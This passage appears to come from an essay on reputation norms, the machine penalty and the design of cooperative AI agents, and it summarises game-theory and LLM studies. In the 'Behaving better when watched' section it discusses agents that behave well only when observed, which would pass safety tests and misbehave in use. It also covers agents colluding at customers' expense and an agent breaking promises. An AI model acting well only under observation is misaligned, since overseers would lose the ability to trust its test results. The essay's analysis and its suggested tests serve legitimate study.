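In the last row, image scoring differs from the other two. Suppose a firm that never pays its debts asks a fishing agent for fuel on credit, and the agent refuses. Theorists call this a justified defection. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* treats judgements about people with bad reputations as the crucial ones, since it is easy to agree about the rest. Under image scoring, the agent loses its good reputation for refusing, so an agent that cares about its reputation has a reason to supply a known cheat. Under standing and stern judging,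 the agent keeps its good reputation, and under stern judging it would have lost that reputation by supplying the fuel.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule, the strictest of the three, emerged when simulated groups with different rules competed. They credit its lack of ambiguity. A donor always has one right choice, and a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one by choosing correctly once.

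### How one mistake spreads

Stern judging works well only if everybody agrees about who is good. Suppose everyone in a group has a good reputation, but then Ida, and only Ida, hears a false report that Tom refused to help somebody. Rosa then helps Tom, and later Ida refuses to help him.

Under image scoring, everyone approves of Rosa and disapproves of Ida, because the rule depends only on what they did. The group doesn't disagree about anyone new, but refusals can spread. Whoever refuses Ida next also gets a bad reputation, and so does whoever refuses that person. The chain stops only when someone with a bad reputation gets a chance to help before they need help.

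The mistake spreads less under standing. Everyone still approves of Rosa. Ida thinks her refusal was justified and the others think it was wrong, but anyone who then refuses Ida keeps a good name with everyone except her. Ida can recover her good name by helping anyone.

Under stern judging, observers can disagree about Rosa even when she helps. The others approve, but Ida thinks Rosa helped a bad person and now considers her bad too. Ida will also condemn anyone who helps Rosa. Under this rule, observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under standing, they disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses, and under image scoring they never do.

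Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated groups in which observers misread 5% of acts and did not share their opinions. A third of the players followed one of the more complex rules, a third always helped and a third never did. Players who used stern judging assigned good and bad reputations at random. Those who used standing gave a good reputation to 31% of the players who never helped, because that rule counts refusing to help another bad player as good.

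When players could switch to whichever strategy earned the highest payoff, players who never helped took over more than 99% of the time under both rules. A more complicated rule called consistent standing survived, but average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

With a shared record, the harm from the false report stays mostly with Tom. If everyone believes the report, he loses help unfairly, but under standing or stern judging those who refuse him keep their good names, and he can repair his own by helping someone with a good name. Where a shared record isn't possible, a finer scale than good or bad can help, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, presumably because a single mistake then lowers someone's score without ruining it.

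### The rules that models apply

People already ask language models for advice about how others have behaved, so the rules models use to judge that behavior could affect human reputations as well as agents'. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to judge the donor "good" or "bad".

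Nearly all the models rated helping good people as good and refusing to help them as bad. Most also rated helping bad people as good but differed on refusing to help them, which put them between image scoring and standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population that judged everyone by a single rule and copied the most successful strategy. When everybody shared the same opinions and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Under shunning, only helping good people counts as good, and any act towards bad people counts as bad.

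When people kept their opinions private, the order reversed. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had produced the most cooperation, now produced almost none, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. This fits the story of Ida and Tom, because observers have less to disagree about when a rule ignores the recipient's reputation.

Cooperation also depended on consistent judgements. GPT-4o's average judgements looked close to the standing norm, but it occasionally approved of people who had refused to help someone with a good reputation, and that was enough to keep cooperation low. Its judgements also varied with the sex and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the kind of help someone needed.

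Asking a model to promote cooperation can backfire. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. That shift would help if opinions were private, but it would reduce cooperation in a group with a shared record. The models seem to have applied the simple rule that helping is good and refusing is bad, without accounting for what happens when everybody judges that way.

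The simulation uses models from early 2025 or before, and it assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict, which exaggerates any model's influence. But a marketplace that used one model to rate all its traders would come fairly close to that assumption. Its operator should choose the rating rule explicitly, and should prefer standing or stern judging only if all the traders can see the same record.

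### Gossip between agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents had no official record and built reputations by gossiping. No two agents met more than once, and each agent alternated between giving and receiving. After each meeting the recipient could send the whole group a message about the donor. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own long-term payoff.

Helping can pay even for a selfish agent in this game. The agent gives up *c* now, and if it keeps its good name it receives *b* in the next round. If it values a gain one round later at a fraction γ of the same gain today, helping is worthwhile when

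γ × *b* ≥ *c*.

If help is worth five times its cost, a γ of 0.2 or more is enough. But everyone refusing to help is also stable, so gossip makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped between 69% and 100% of the time with it. When the agents knew the number of rounds in advance, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as selfish players should. Some ordinary chat models helped anyway. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, helped 36% of the time without gossip, although its instructions gave it no reason to.

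Lies did less damage than the theory might suggest. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents checked this gossip against their own experience and so still earned more than the liars. Replacing the messages with a single digit for good or bad sharply reduced cooperation when the agents had not agreed what the digits meant, and some models did worse even when they had. Messages written as sentences may help because they can include the reason for a refusal, which is needed to judge standing.

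A developer could reasonably make an agent's cooperation depend on reputation, but would need to decide whose judgement the agent relies on. An agent that represents a buyer should consider whether a seller has cheated others. It shouldn't refuse a good deal just because the seller once helped someone with a bad reputation, unless that help suggests a risk to the buyer.

### Surveillance and newcomers

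More discerning rules require observers to know more. Image scoring requires a record of what each agent did, while standing and stern judging also require the other party's identity and its reputation at the time. When agents act for businesses, such a record could reveal who is buying from whom. A marketplace could publish only whether each side kept its agreement, without the price or terms, but someone would still have to see enough of the deal to judge that. Zhu and colleagues also warn of defamation and unfair exclusion. An agent that loses its good reputation because of a false report needs a way to challenge the report.

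Newcomers have no record, and if a group treats them as bad, honest ones may never get the chance to prove themselves. Stern judging makes this worse by condemning anyone who helps them. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, players under one of the other rules could never gain a good reputation if everyone started with a bad one. If the group instead treats newcomers as good, a cheat can come back under a new name. That is fairly difficult for people, but anyone can start a new copy of an AI agent in seconds. Asking newcomers for a deposit larger than they could gain by cheating would deter returning cheats without excluding honest newcomers who can afford it.

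Groups may also apply different rules to insiders and outsiders. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a majority of 45 learning agents and a minority of 5. When observers used stern judging for everyone, cooperation was high and the two groups received similar payoffs. When they used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, often only the majority benefited from cooperation. A reputation system can therefore be parochial even if every judgement follows its rules.

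### Behaving better when watched

Concern for reputation can also lead people to do the right thing only when others will find out. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents with human personas watched another player keep all of a $10 stake, and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. When the agents knew that their next partner would learn of the decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when they knew that the partner would not.

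Punishing in public can earn the punisher trust. In the human experiment that Cross and colleagues imitated, people sent 62% of their money to a partner who had punished and 45% to one who hadn't. The trust was justified, because punishers returned a larger share of what they received.

Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to a sincere wish to enforce fairness. They have not yet tested this prediction in people. The explanation also reveals little about GPT-4o's own preferences, because agents without personas punished every time. But the difference does show that telling an agent its choice is private can change what the agent does.

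Only agents that stand in for people in research should reproduce this difference, and only if people show it. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating a customer but would lose 40 in future business if anyone found out. If it aims only to maximize money, it will cheat whenever it estimates the chance of discovery to be below 25%. Checking a third of its deals at random would keep it honest, but if it could tell which deals would be checked, it would cheat in the rest.

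People watch one another to support cooperation partly because they cannot directly give one another better motives. A developer can at least try to give an agent better motives. Safety testing is a further reason to try, because tests are a form of observation, and an agent that behaves well only when watched will look better in tests than it is in use. This could easily happen. A tester who stopped after nine rounds, for example, would have missed Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the tenth.

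Developers can test for this problem by giving an agent the same decision with and without an audience, as Cross and colleagues did, and by including a final round in which nobody can respond. These tests work only if the agent believes what it is told about who is watching. An agent that suspects the private condition is also a test has the same reason to behave well in both conditions.

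## Whether people cooperate better with human-like AI agents

An AI agent that behaves the same with and without an audience is unlike most people, and some would count that against it. The argument from recognisability holds that people cooperate only with partners whose conduct they recognise, so AI agents should act as people do, even where people act badly. A skipper might feel uneasy, for example, about dealing with a fishing agent that never bluffs and never breaks a promise. Unlike the argument for copying, this one doesn't require a trait to do any good by itself. The trait only has to make the agent familiar. The argument has four premises:

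- People cooperate less with AI agents than with one another.
- They do so because the agents' conduct is unfamiliar.
- Agents with human faults would therefore get more cooperation.
- The extra cooperation would outweigh the harm that the faults do.

### The machine penalty

People usually cooperate less with machines than with humans, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 2,905 people who played five two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the players, who still received the money, so treating ChatGPT badly hurt a person.

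| Share of participants who | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner does too | 76% | 70% |
| Trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Make the usual choice in a game where both players want to match | 69% | 60% |

The penalty was between 6 and 12 percentage points, which is large enough to matter. But about half of the participants cooperated with ChatGPT even in the prisoner's dilemma, so a partner doesn't have to seem human for people to cooperate with it.

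Some experiments may overstate the penalty because nobody receives the machine's winnings, so a player who takes money from it harms no one. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment designed to test this by giving the machine's earnings to its programmer, to another participant or to nobody. The lack of a human recipient can't explain Dvorak and colleagues' result, because a real person's earnings were always at stake.

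The second premise, that unfamiliar conduct causes the penalty, fits Dvorak and colleagues' results badly. Participants chose separately for a human partner and for ChatGPT, so in most of the games they were reacting to the label before ChatGPT had done anything. Its decisions weren't recognisably strange either, since a further 647 people could tell them from human decisions only when they also saw written justifications. Some players were also allowed to personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism. The other players thought the personalised version matched the preferences of the person it represented somewhat better, but they treated it no better.

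When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, the penalty disappeared, even though they expected many partners to have delegated the decision. An older experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, is consistent with this. It paired people with a human or a bot in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sometimes misinformed them about which it was. The bots got more cooperation from people than human partners did, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with bots.

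Dvorak and colleagues' participants expected the AI to be a little less trustworthy and cooperative than a person. An agent that copied human faults would confirm that expectation. This counts against a possible defence of the argument, which is that people expect machines to behave strangely and that familiar conduct would gradually correct this.

### Exploiting machines that cooperate

Low expectations are only part of the explanation, because people also exploit machines that they expect to cooperate. In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, 604 Americans played a single game with either a person or an AI agent. Some played a prisoner's dilemma and others played a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. Participants expected machines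 to be about as cooperative as people, but cooperated with them less. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine.

A person can correctly expect a partner to cooperate and still defect. Dvorak and colleagues found a milder version of this. Participants whom ChatGPT had already trusted with money returned about 8% less than participants whom a person had trusted. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. Giving AI agents human faults would not obviously create that feeling of obligation, since people don't usually feel more obliged to those who treat them worse.

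The later replication is even harder to reconcile with the second premise. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the same games with 600 people in Japan, with translated instructions and similar stakes. The Japanese players cooperated with AI agents as much as with people and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted at least some exploitation in Japan. Since the games were the same in both countries, the difference must come from the players.

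The reason for the difference is less clear. Karpus and colleagues discuss Japanese traditions in which objects can have souls, but they also cite surveys in which Japanese people viewed robots less favourably than Westerners did. More than two-thirds of the Japanese players were men, all came from one crowdsourcing site, and they played in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Chinese students show the penalty too, so it is not exclusively Western.

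### Agents that sometimes break their word

The main evidence for the third premise comes from *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,152 of those students played a prisoner's dilemma against other students or against agents built on GPT-4. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner, so nobody could build up a relationship. Before each decision, each player sent two written messages to the other and could promise anything in them.

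The agents had the same instructions except for a short description of their character. The cooperative agent cared about its partner's payoff as well as its own, while the selfish agent cared only about its own. The fair agent aimed to maximise its own payoff but also cared about fairness and about its partner, though less than about itself. None had instructions to keep or break promises.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The table gives their results, with 144 students in each row. The last column compares how often students cooperated with each kind of agent with how often they cooperated with each other.

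| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the agent broke | Student cooperation, compared with human partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

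The difference of 3.8 points for the fair agent isn't statistically significant, which is why Wang and colleagues say that it overcame the machine penalty. But a penalty of up to 13 points is within the margin of error. Students also broke more of their agreements with the fair agent than with each other, and overall cooperation was similar partly because they reached more agreements with the agent.

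"Imperfectly fair" means that the agent usually cooperated but broke about one agreement in ten. Experts who read its reasoning attributed these breaches mainly to fear of being cheated and dislike of an unequal result. Wang and colleagues argue that such imperfection makes an agent seem more human, but the fair agent still broke far fewer agreements than the students, who broke nearly half of those they made with one another. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted to all three kinds of agent, cooperation falls well before an agent breaks 45% of its promises. If people cooperated best with the conduct they know best, such an agent should have done better than the fair one.

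The breaches can't have worked by making defection less profitable. A student who defects on an agent that always keeps its word gains 10 points. If the agent breaks one agreement in ten, the average gain from defecting rises to about 12, because defecting also protects the student from being the only cooperator. Agents also could not punish students who had cheated them, because every partner was new.

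Students did trust the cooperative agent. They rated it 2.4 for trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for other students, and they also rated it the fairest of all. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* suggests that a warmer manner can help an agent win trust, but trust was not enough to secure cooperation here. People who trust a partner may be more willing to take a risk on them, yet still exploit them if they seem safe. Students may have seen the cooperative agent as a pushover. They rated it less intelligent than the fair agent, and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with agents much better than perceived trustworthiness did.

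The experiment also can't show that broken promises caused the extra cooperation. The fair and cooperative agents had different characters, so their messages differed along with their choices. They also played with different groups of students. All the groups that played the fair agent were in Xi'an, while those that played the cooperative and selfish agents were in Kunming or Taiyuan. Among students who knew what their partners were, the human comparison group was also in a different city from the fair agent's group and had a lower share of women (48% against 68%).

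The other half of the students knew only that a partner might be a machine or a person. Among them, the fair agent's advantage over the cooperative one was 4.1 percentage points rather than 13.1, and it wasn't statistically significant. A better test would give two agents identical messages, have one break a tenth of its agreements at random, and assign students from the same city to each.

### A label that made no difference

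The penalty may not appear in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a bot in a ten-round public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to each of the four players. Half the groups heard that the fourth player was an AI and half that it was human. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the previous round's average.

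The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under either label. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. When participants later played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone from their group, the label again made no detectable difference.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, because the two experiments gave people very different opportunities to penalise a machine. Wang's students knew which choices their partner had made and could take points from that partner alone. Mutzner's participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done, and each token they withheld from it also reduced the payoff of each of the two other people by 0.375 tokens. They barely reacted to whether the bot gave everything or nothing, so a strong reaction to its name would have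 been surprising. Wang's players could also exchange messages, and so make and break promises, while Mutzner's players couldn't communicate.

The human majority may also have mattered. Mutzner and colleagues cite work by Makovi and colleagues in which the penalty did appear when participants thought all the other members of their group were machines. Letting members punish one another raised cooperation but did not close the gap, which closed when they could also reward one another.

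An agent that shares a team's work with several people therefore has little need for human faults, at least where nobody tracks individual contributions. The third premise is most likely to hold when one person deals with one identified machine, as in a negotiation. Even there, the evidence for it comes mainly from Wang and colleagues' comparison of agents that differed in several ways.

The fourth premise is even weaker. When the fair agent broke a promise to a student who kept theirs, it gained 10 points and the student lost 60. Outside the laboratory, the victim might be a small supplier that had turned down other customers because of the promise. Rewards and sanctions can also reduce the penalty, and an agent can avoid being a pushover without lying by promising only what it will do.

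Hiding that an agent is a machine would also reduce the penalty, but it would withhold that fact from people who would want to know it. It could also make delegation more common. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, participants delegated 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partners could not find out, and 38% when they could.

### What people think an agent should do

If people wanted agents to behave like humans, they would presumably judge an act the same way whether a human or an agent did it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, by Niszczota and Antoniou, tested this in two experiments with 2,658 people in total. Participants rated how socially appropriate different choices were and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for reporting what they thought others approved of instead of their own preferences.

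In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each of the 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was in a dictator game. For half of them, a person divided the money, and for the rest, a language model did it on a person's behalf. Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate, but eight of the 11 splits got lower ratings when the model made them. The gap was widest for giving away £4 (0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1) and almost as wide for the equal split (0.20).

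In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated the rejection of offers in an ultimatum game. They accepted rejections by a model as readily as rejections by a person, and they judged it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want to punish the person who delegated the decision to the model.

Participants found it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made it than if a person had. An offer of 8 out of 10 leaves the model's principal with only 2, and people seem to think that a model should not be so generous with somebody else's money. This is a norm for representatives, and a model would not learn it by copying how people spend their own money. The result also supports the earlier doubts about giving a buyer's agent a sense of guilt.

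What people call appropriate may differ from what they do. Dvorak and colleagues' participants demanded slightly higher offers from ChatGPT than from a person, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou found no such difference in what people considered appropriate. Both of their samples were also from Western countries, and the contrast between Japan and the United States suggests that the same norms may not hold elsewhere.

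### Refusing offers to teach an AI

How people choose to train AI agents could also show what they want from them. In the five experiments of *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people responded to offers in an ultimatum game. Those who knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers gave up money to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

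*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two earlier experiments that used this procedure. Each participant received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half supposedly from people and half from an AI. A picture of a webcam reminded some participants that an AI was learning from their answers. In the first experiment, participants who expected to meet this AI in a later session rejected more offers of $3 or less than a control group did. In the second, participants training an AI that only other people would meet rejected unfair offers about as often as those training one they would meet themselves, so self-interest can't fully explain the rejections.

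These experiments are weak evidence that people would still want AI agents to refuse unfair offers if they knew what their choice would lead to and had something real to lose. Participants received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. They also didn't know how the AI would learn. Rejecting $3 might teach an AI that makes offers to be more generous, or teach an AI that receives offers to turn down $3 on somebody's behalf, and a person could easily want the first without the second.

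The 2024 experiments give another reason for doubt. When participants returned and were told that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Some participants may instead have decided that refusing was right, but either way they were no longer refusing in order to teach the AI.

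Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had people train an AI to respond to offers. The AI would later receive proposals from the participants themselves or from others. Participants who would be making the proposals could profit from accepting low offers during training, because this earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

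That conclusion treats deliberation as working out how to earn the most. Somebody could think carefully, decide that an AI should stand up for fairness, and accept the loss. The experiment shows that these choices didn't maximise participants' earnings, but not whether participants had thought them through. To find out, researchers could show each participant what an AI trained on their answers would do and how much it would gain or lose, raise the stakes, and then let them change their answers.

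A developer can't assume that recorded choices show how people normally behave. Suppose people reject an offer of $3 out of $10 in 40% of cases in ordinary play, but in 60% when they know they are training an AI. An agent trained on the second set of choices would refuse more often than people normally do. This is an error if the agent stands in for people in research. If it acts on their behalf, the 60% rate might be closer to what they want, or it might reflect a gesture that cost them less than a cent.

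Developers could collect choices closer to people's ordinary behaviour by not telling them about the training, but that would mean using their behaviour without their knowledge. It would be better to record whether each person knew, and ask separately what they would do themselves and what they would want an agent to do with their money. This is more urgent for products that keep learning from their users, because of the habit that Treiman and colleagues found. Users who are told that a bargaining app is learning from them could refuse more offers, including offers they receive elsewhere, and the app could then learn from the refusals it had caused.

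## Dispositions designed to improve on the human ones

A developer could work out which refusals would do the most good and train an agent to make those, rather than copy people's refusals from recorded choices. It could do the same for punishment, guilt and promises. But "the most good" has several meanings, and they can favour different designs.

### What counts as better

Suppose two firms, Alder and Brook, share a fishery. Without an agreement, they overfish and earn 40 each. If they agree to use Alder's large boats, Alder earns 90 and Brook earns 30. If they agree to use small boats, each earns 50. The large boats bring a higher total, 120 against 100, but Brook would reject them because it earns more without an agreement. The small boats are the only plan both firms could accept, and they also bring equal shares.

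The conflict disappears if Alder can pay Brook. A payment of 30 leaves each firm with 60, which is better than the small boats by every standard. Payments would help less if Alder could earn 70 without an agreement, because it would then refuse an equal split of the 120. Any rule that both firms could accept would have to give Alder more than half.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be changed to make somebody better off without making anyone else worse off. Under this definition, neither a 98–2 split of a fixed sum nor an equal split counts as conflict, so agents can avoid conflict without being fair.

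They also warn about collusion, in which agents cooperate at somebody else's expense. Alder's and Brook's agents could agree to keep the price of fish high. The agreement would raise both firms' profits and could divide them equally, but their customers would object. A rule that everyone could accept has to account for people outside the deal.

### Refusing with a chosen probability

An agent could reject low offers just often enough that proposers gain nothing by making them. Accepting every offer would encourage low ones, while rejecting everything below half would lose whole deals over small disagreements.

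Suppose a proposer is dividing 100 and the responder thinks half is fair. If the proposer offers *s*, it keeps 100 − *s* when the responder accepts. For any offer below half, the responder accepts with a probability just under

50 / (100 − *s*).

An offer of 20 leaves the proposer with 80, so the responder accepts just under 62.5% of the time. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 50 it would be certain to get by offering half. The responder should also widen this gap a little as offers fall, so that lower offers earn the proposer less on average.

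The table compares this rule with human acceptance rates from *Ultimatum Game*, a decision theory page on the website Arbital. The last two columns show those rates and what a proposer earns from human responders.

| Offer out of 100 | The rule accepts | Responder's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Always | 50 | 96% | 48 |
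| 40 | Just under 83% | 33 | 79% | 47 |
| 30 | Just under 71% | 21 | 45% | 32 |
| 20 | Just under 62.5% | 12.5 | 27% | 22 |
| 10 | Just under 56% | 5.6 | 20% | 18 |

People reduce a proposer's earnings from low offers far more than is needed to make offering half more profitable. A proposer who offers them 20 earns 22 on average, and any average below 48 would be enough.

An agent that always accepts gets the full 20 from that offer, but proposers who know this will offer it next to nothing. An agent that always rejects low offers deters such offers as well as the rule does, but if it receives an offer of 20 anyway, it gets nothing, while an agent following the rule gets 12.5 on average.

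A proposer may make a low offer because it honestly disagrees with the responder about what is fair. Suppose the proposer found the customer, believes this entitles it to 60 out of 100, and offers 40. If the responder always insists on half, both sides get nothing. Under the rule, the responder accepts about five times in six, so the proposer averages just under 50 and the responder 33. The proposer does no better than it would with an even split, so it has no reason to fake such a belief. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that a low offer may be an honest mistake, and that the purpose of refusing isn't to retaliate.

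The idea goes back to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, though his version did not involve chance. Yudkowsky imagined two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, but its partner thinks the fair split is 13 for itself and 11 for the first agent. If the first agent gave in, others would have a reason to exaggerate their claims. It can safely settle for 10 if its partner gets only 11, because the partner would have done better by accepting 12 each, and both still get more than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

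A price alone can't produce such a compromise, because whatever the buyer loses, the seller gains. Refusing at random some of the time can, because both sides lose out when a deal fails. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) notes that Yudkowsky added random refusal only after the 2013 post. If half of the $40 gain is fair, the buyer's agent would accept the $68 price for the bicycle about 52% of the time, assuming it knows roughly what the seller stands to gain.

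A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful method, in which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. A proposer who claims 60 would get 50, the responder would get 40, and 10 would go to neither. The responder would do better than its average of 33 under the original rule. But the proposer would get 50 whatever share it named for the responder, so a proposer with the slightest ill will could name 4 instead of 40 and lose nothing, whereas under the original rule its average payoff would fall a little with each reduction in its offer.

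Proposers can exploit the rule if they can try again after a refusal. A proposer that offers 20, and then offers half if the responder refuses, averages

0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 50 = 68.75.

A refusal therefore has to end the negotiation. Samin suggests rejecting opening offers, explaining the rule, and leaving only the final offer to chance. But a counterpart may come back with a better offer because it has learned something new, and the responder can't easily tell this from a tactic. The rule fits best where a marketplace allows one final offer and lets both sides check the random draw. Without that check, an agent could announce the rule but accept every offer.

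The rule also works less well when some responders are more accepting. If a fifth of responders accept anything, the rest follow the rule, and proposers can't tell them apart, an offer of 20 earns a proposer 56 on average. To remove the gain, the other responders would have to lower their acceptance rate to 53%. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that people's harsher refusals may make sense for this reason.

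### Sanctions that stop

Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on punishing defectors, but they call vengefulness "a crude instrument" for doing so. They would prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses. This calibration is simple in the public goods game, where a player gains 0.6 tokens for each token it withholds, so a penalty slightly above 0.6 tokens per withheld token makes withholding unprofitable. A player who withheld 5 tokens would lose about 3, and imposing that penalty would cost the punisher about 1 token at the usual rate.

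The group should announce the penalty in advance, since an unexpected penalty can't deter the first offence. It should also say when the penalty ends. If the group forgave free-riders as soon as they resumed contributing, a player could free-ride every other round and gain 12 tokens each time. The penalty should end only once the player has resumed contributing and lost what it gained by free-riding.

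Agents also need a rule against retaliating for a penalty that matches what was announced, because even a proportionate penalty could otherwise start a feud. An agent that thinks the record is wrong should be able to appeal before anyone spends a token on penalizing it.

None of the experiments with AI agents described so far combined all these features. Hammond and colleagues review related methods in which agents, or a system's designer, learn to reward and penalise other agents to get them to cooperate. By early 2025 these methods had worked only with fairly simple learning agents, and nobody had really applied them to language models.

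### Guilt that pays for the damage

A group needs fewer sanctions if agents correct themselves. People who feel guilty about doing wrong often stop and try to make amends. This kind of guilt differs from guilt in the Fehr-Schmidt model, which is a dislike of having more than others, however the difference arose.

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) simulates agents that play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and tend to copy strategies that earn more. A guilt-prone agent defects once, loses some of its payoff as a penalty and then cooperates. An agent with non-social guilt does this with every partner, while one with social guilt gives up some payoff to identify partners who defect without guilt and keeps defecting against them.

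If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, socially guilty agents have the advantage over guiltless defectors when

penalty + 11 × monitoring cost < 9.

The 9 is the gain from nine rounds of mutual cooperation. The cost of monitoring matters a lot because the agent incurs it in every round against a defector. The penalty also has to be slightly higher than the cost of cooperating. If it is lower, agents do better by accepting it and continuing to defect.

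Only social guilt survived when every agent could meet every other, because defectors exploited agents that felt guilty towards everybody. Social guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours, and on a grid of 900 agents it dominated for penalties between about 1 and 8 if monitoring reduced payoffs only slightly. Non-social guilt became common only in networks with a few highly connected agents and a larger benefit from cooperation, where clusters of cooperative agents protected one another. A developer who can't control whom an agent meets should therefore make its guilt depend on how the partner behaves.

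The guilty agents in these simulations punished themselves, and their victims got nothing. It would be better for guilty agents to repair the harm by compensating their victims. A free-rider that withholds 20 tokens in the public goods game gains 12 and costs the other three players 8 each. If it later pays each of them 8, they are no worse off than if it had contributed, and it ends up 12 tokens poorer than if it had contributed. The repayment destroys no tokens, whereas punishing the same free-rider destroys 16.

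Compensation matters more than an apology because it is harder to fake. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) explains that apologising can evolve because it saves both sides from repeated retaliation, but that fake apologisers exploit trusting partners unless something guarantees that the apology is sincere. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock tells Science News, in *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, that it is "basically free" for a chatbot to say sorry. Compensation, however, comes out of the principal's money, so a principal may prefer an agent without guilt. A marketplace could remove that incentive by requiring every agent to compensate those it harms.

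### Agents that mirror people

AI agents might also encourage people to cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated 1,024 players whose willingness to contribute evolved over 10,000 generations. They replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents and compared three policies. Agents that always contributed did not make players more willing to contribute. Players who could control the agents made them contribute but were no more generous themselves. Players contributed more readily when the agents copied them.

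The running example shows why. A contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the player who gives it. If two of the other three players are mirrors, each adds a token of its own, so the contributor gets back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 tokens and even a selfish player should give everything. With one mirror, the contributor gets back only 0.8. In general, if a player has *k* partners, a share ρ of them are mirrors, and the group multiplies contributions by *r*, contributing pays when

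*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (ρ*k* + 1).

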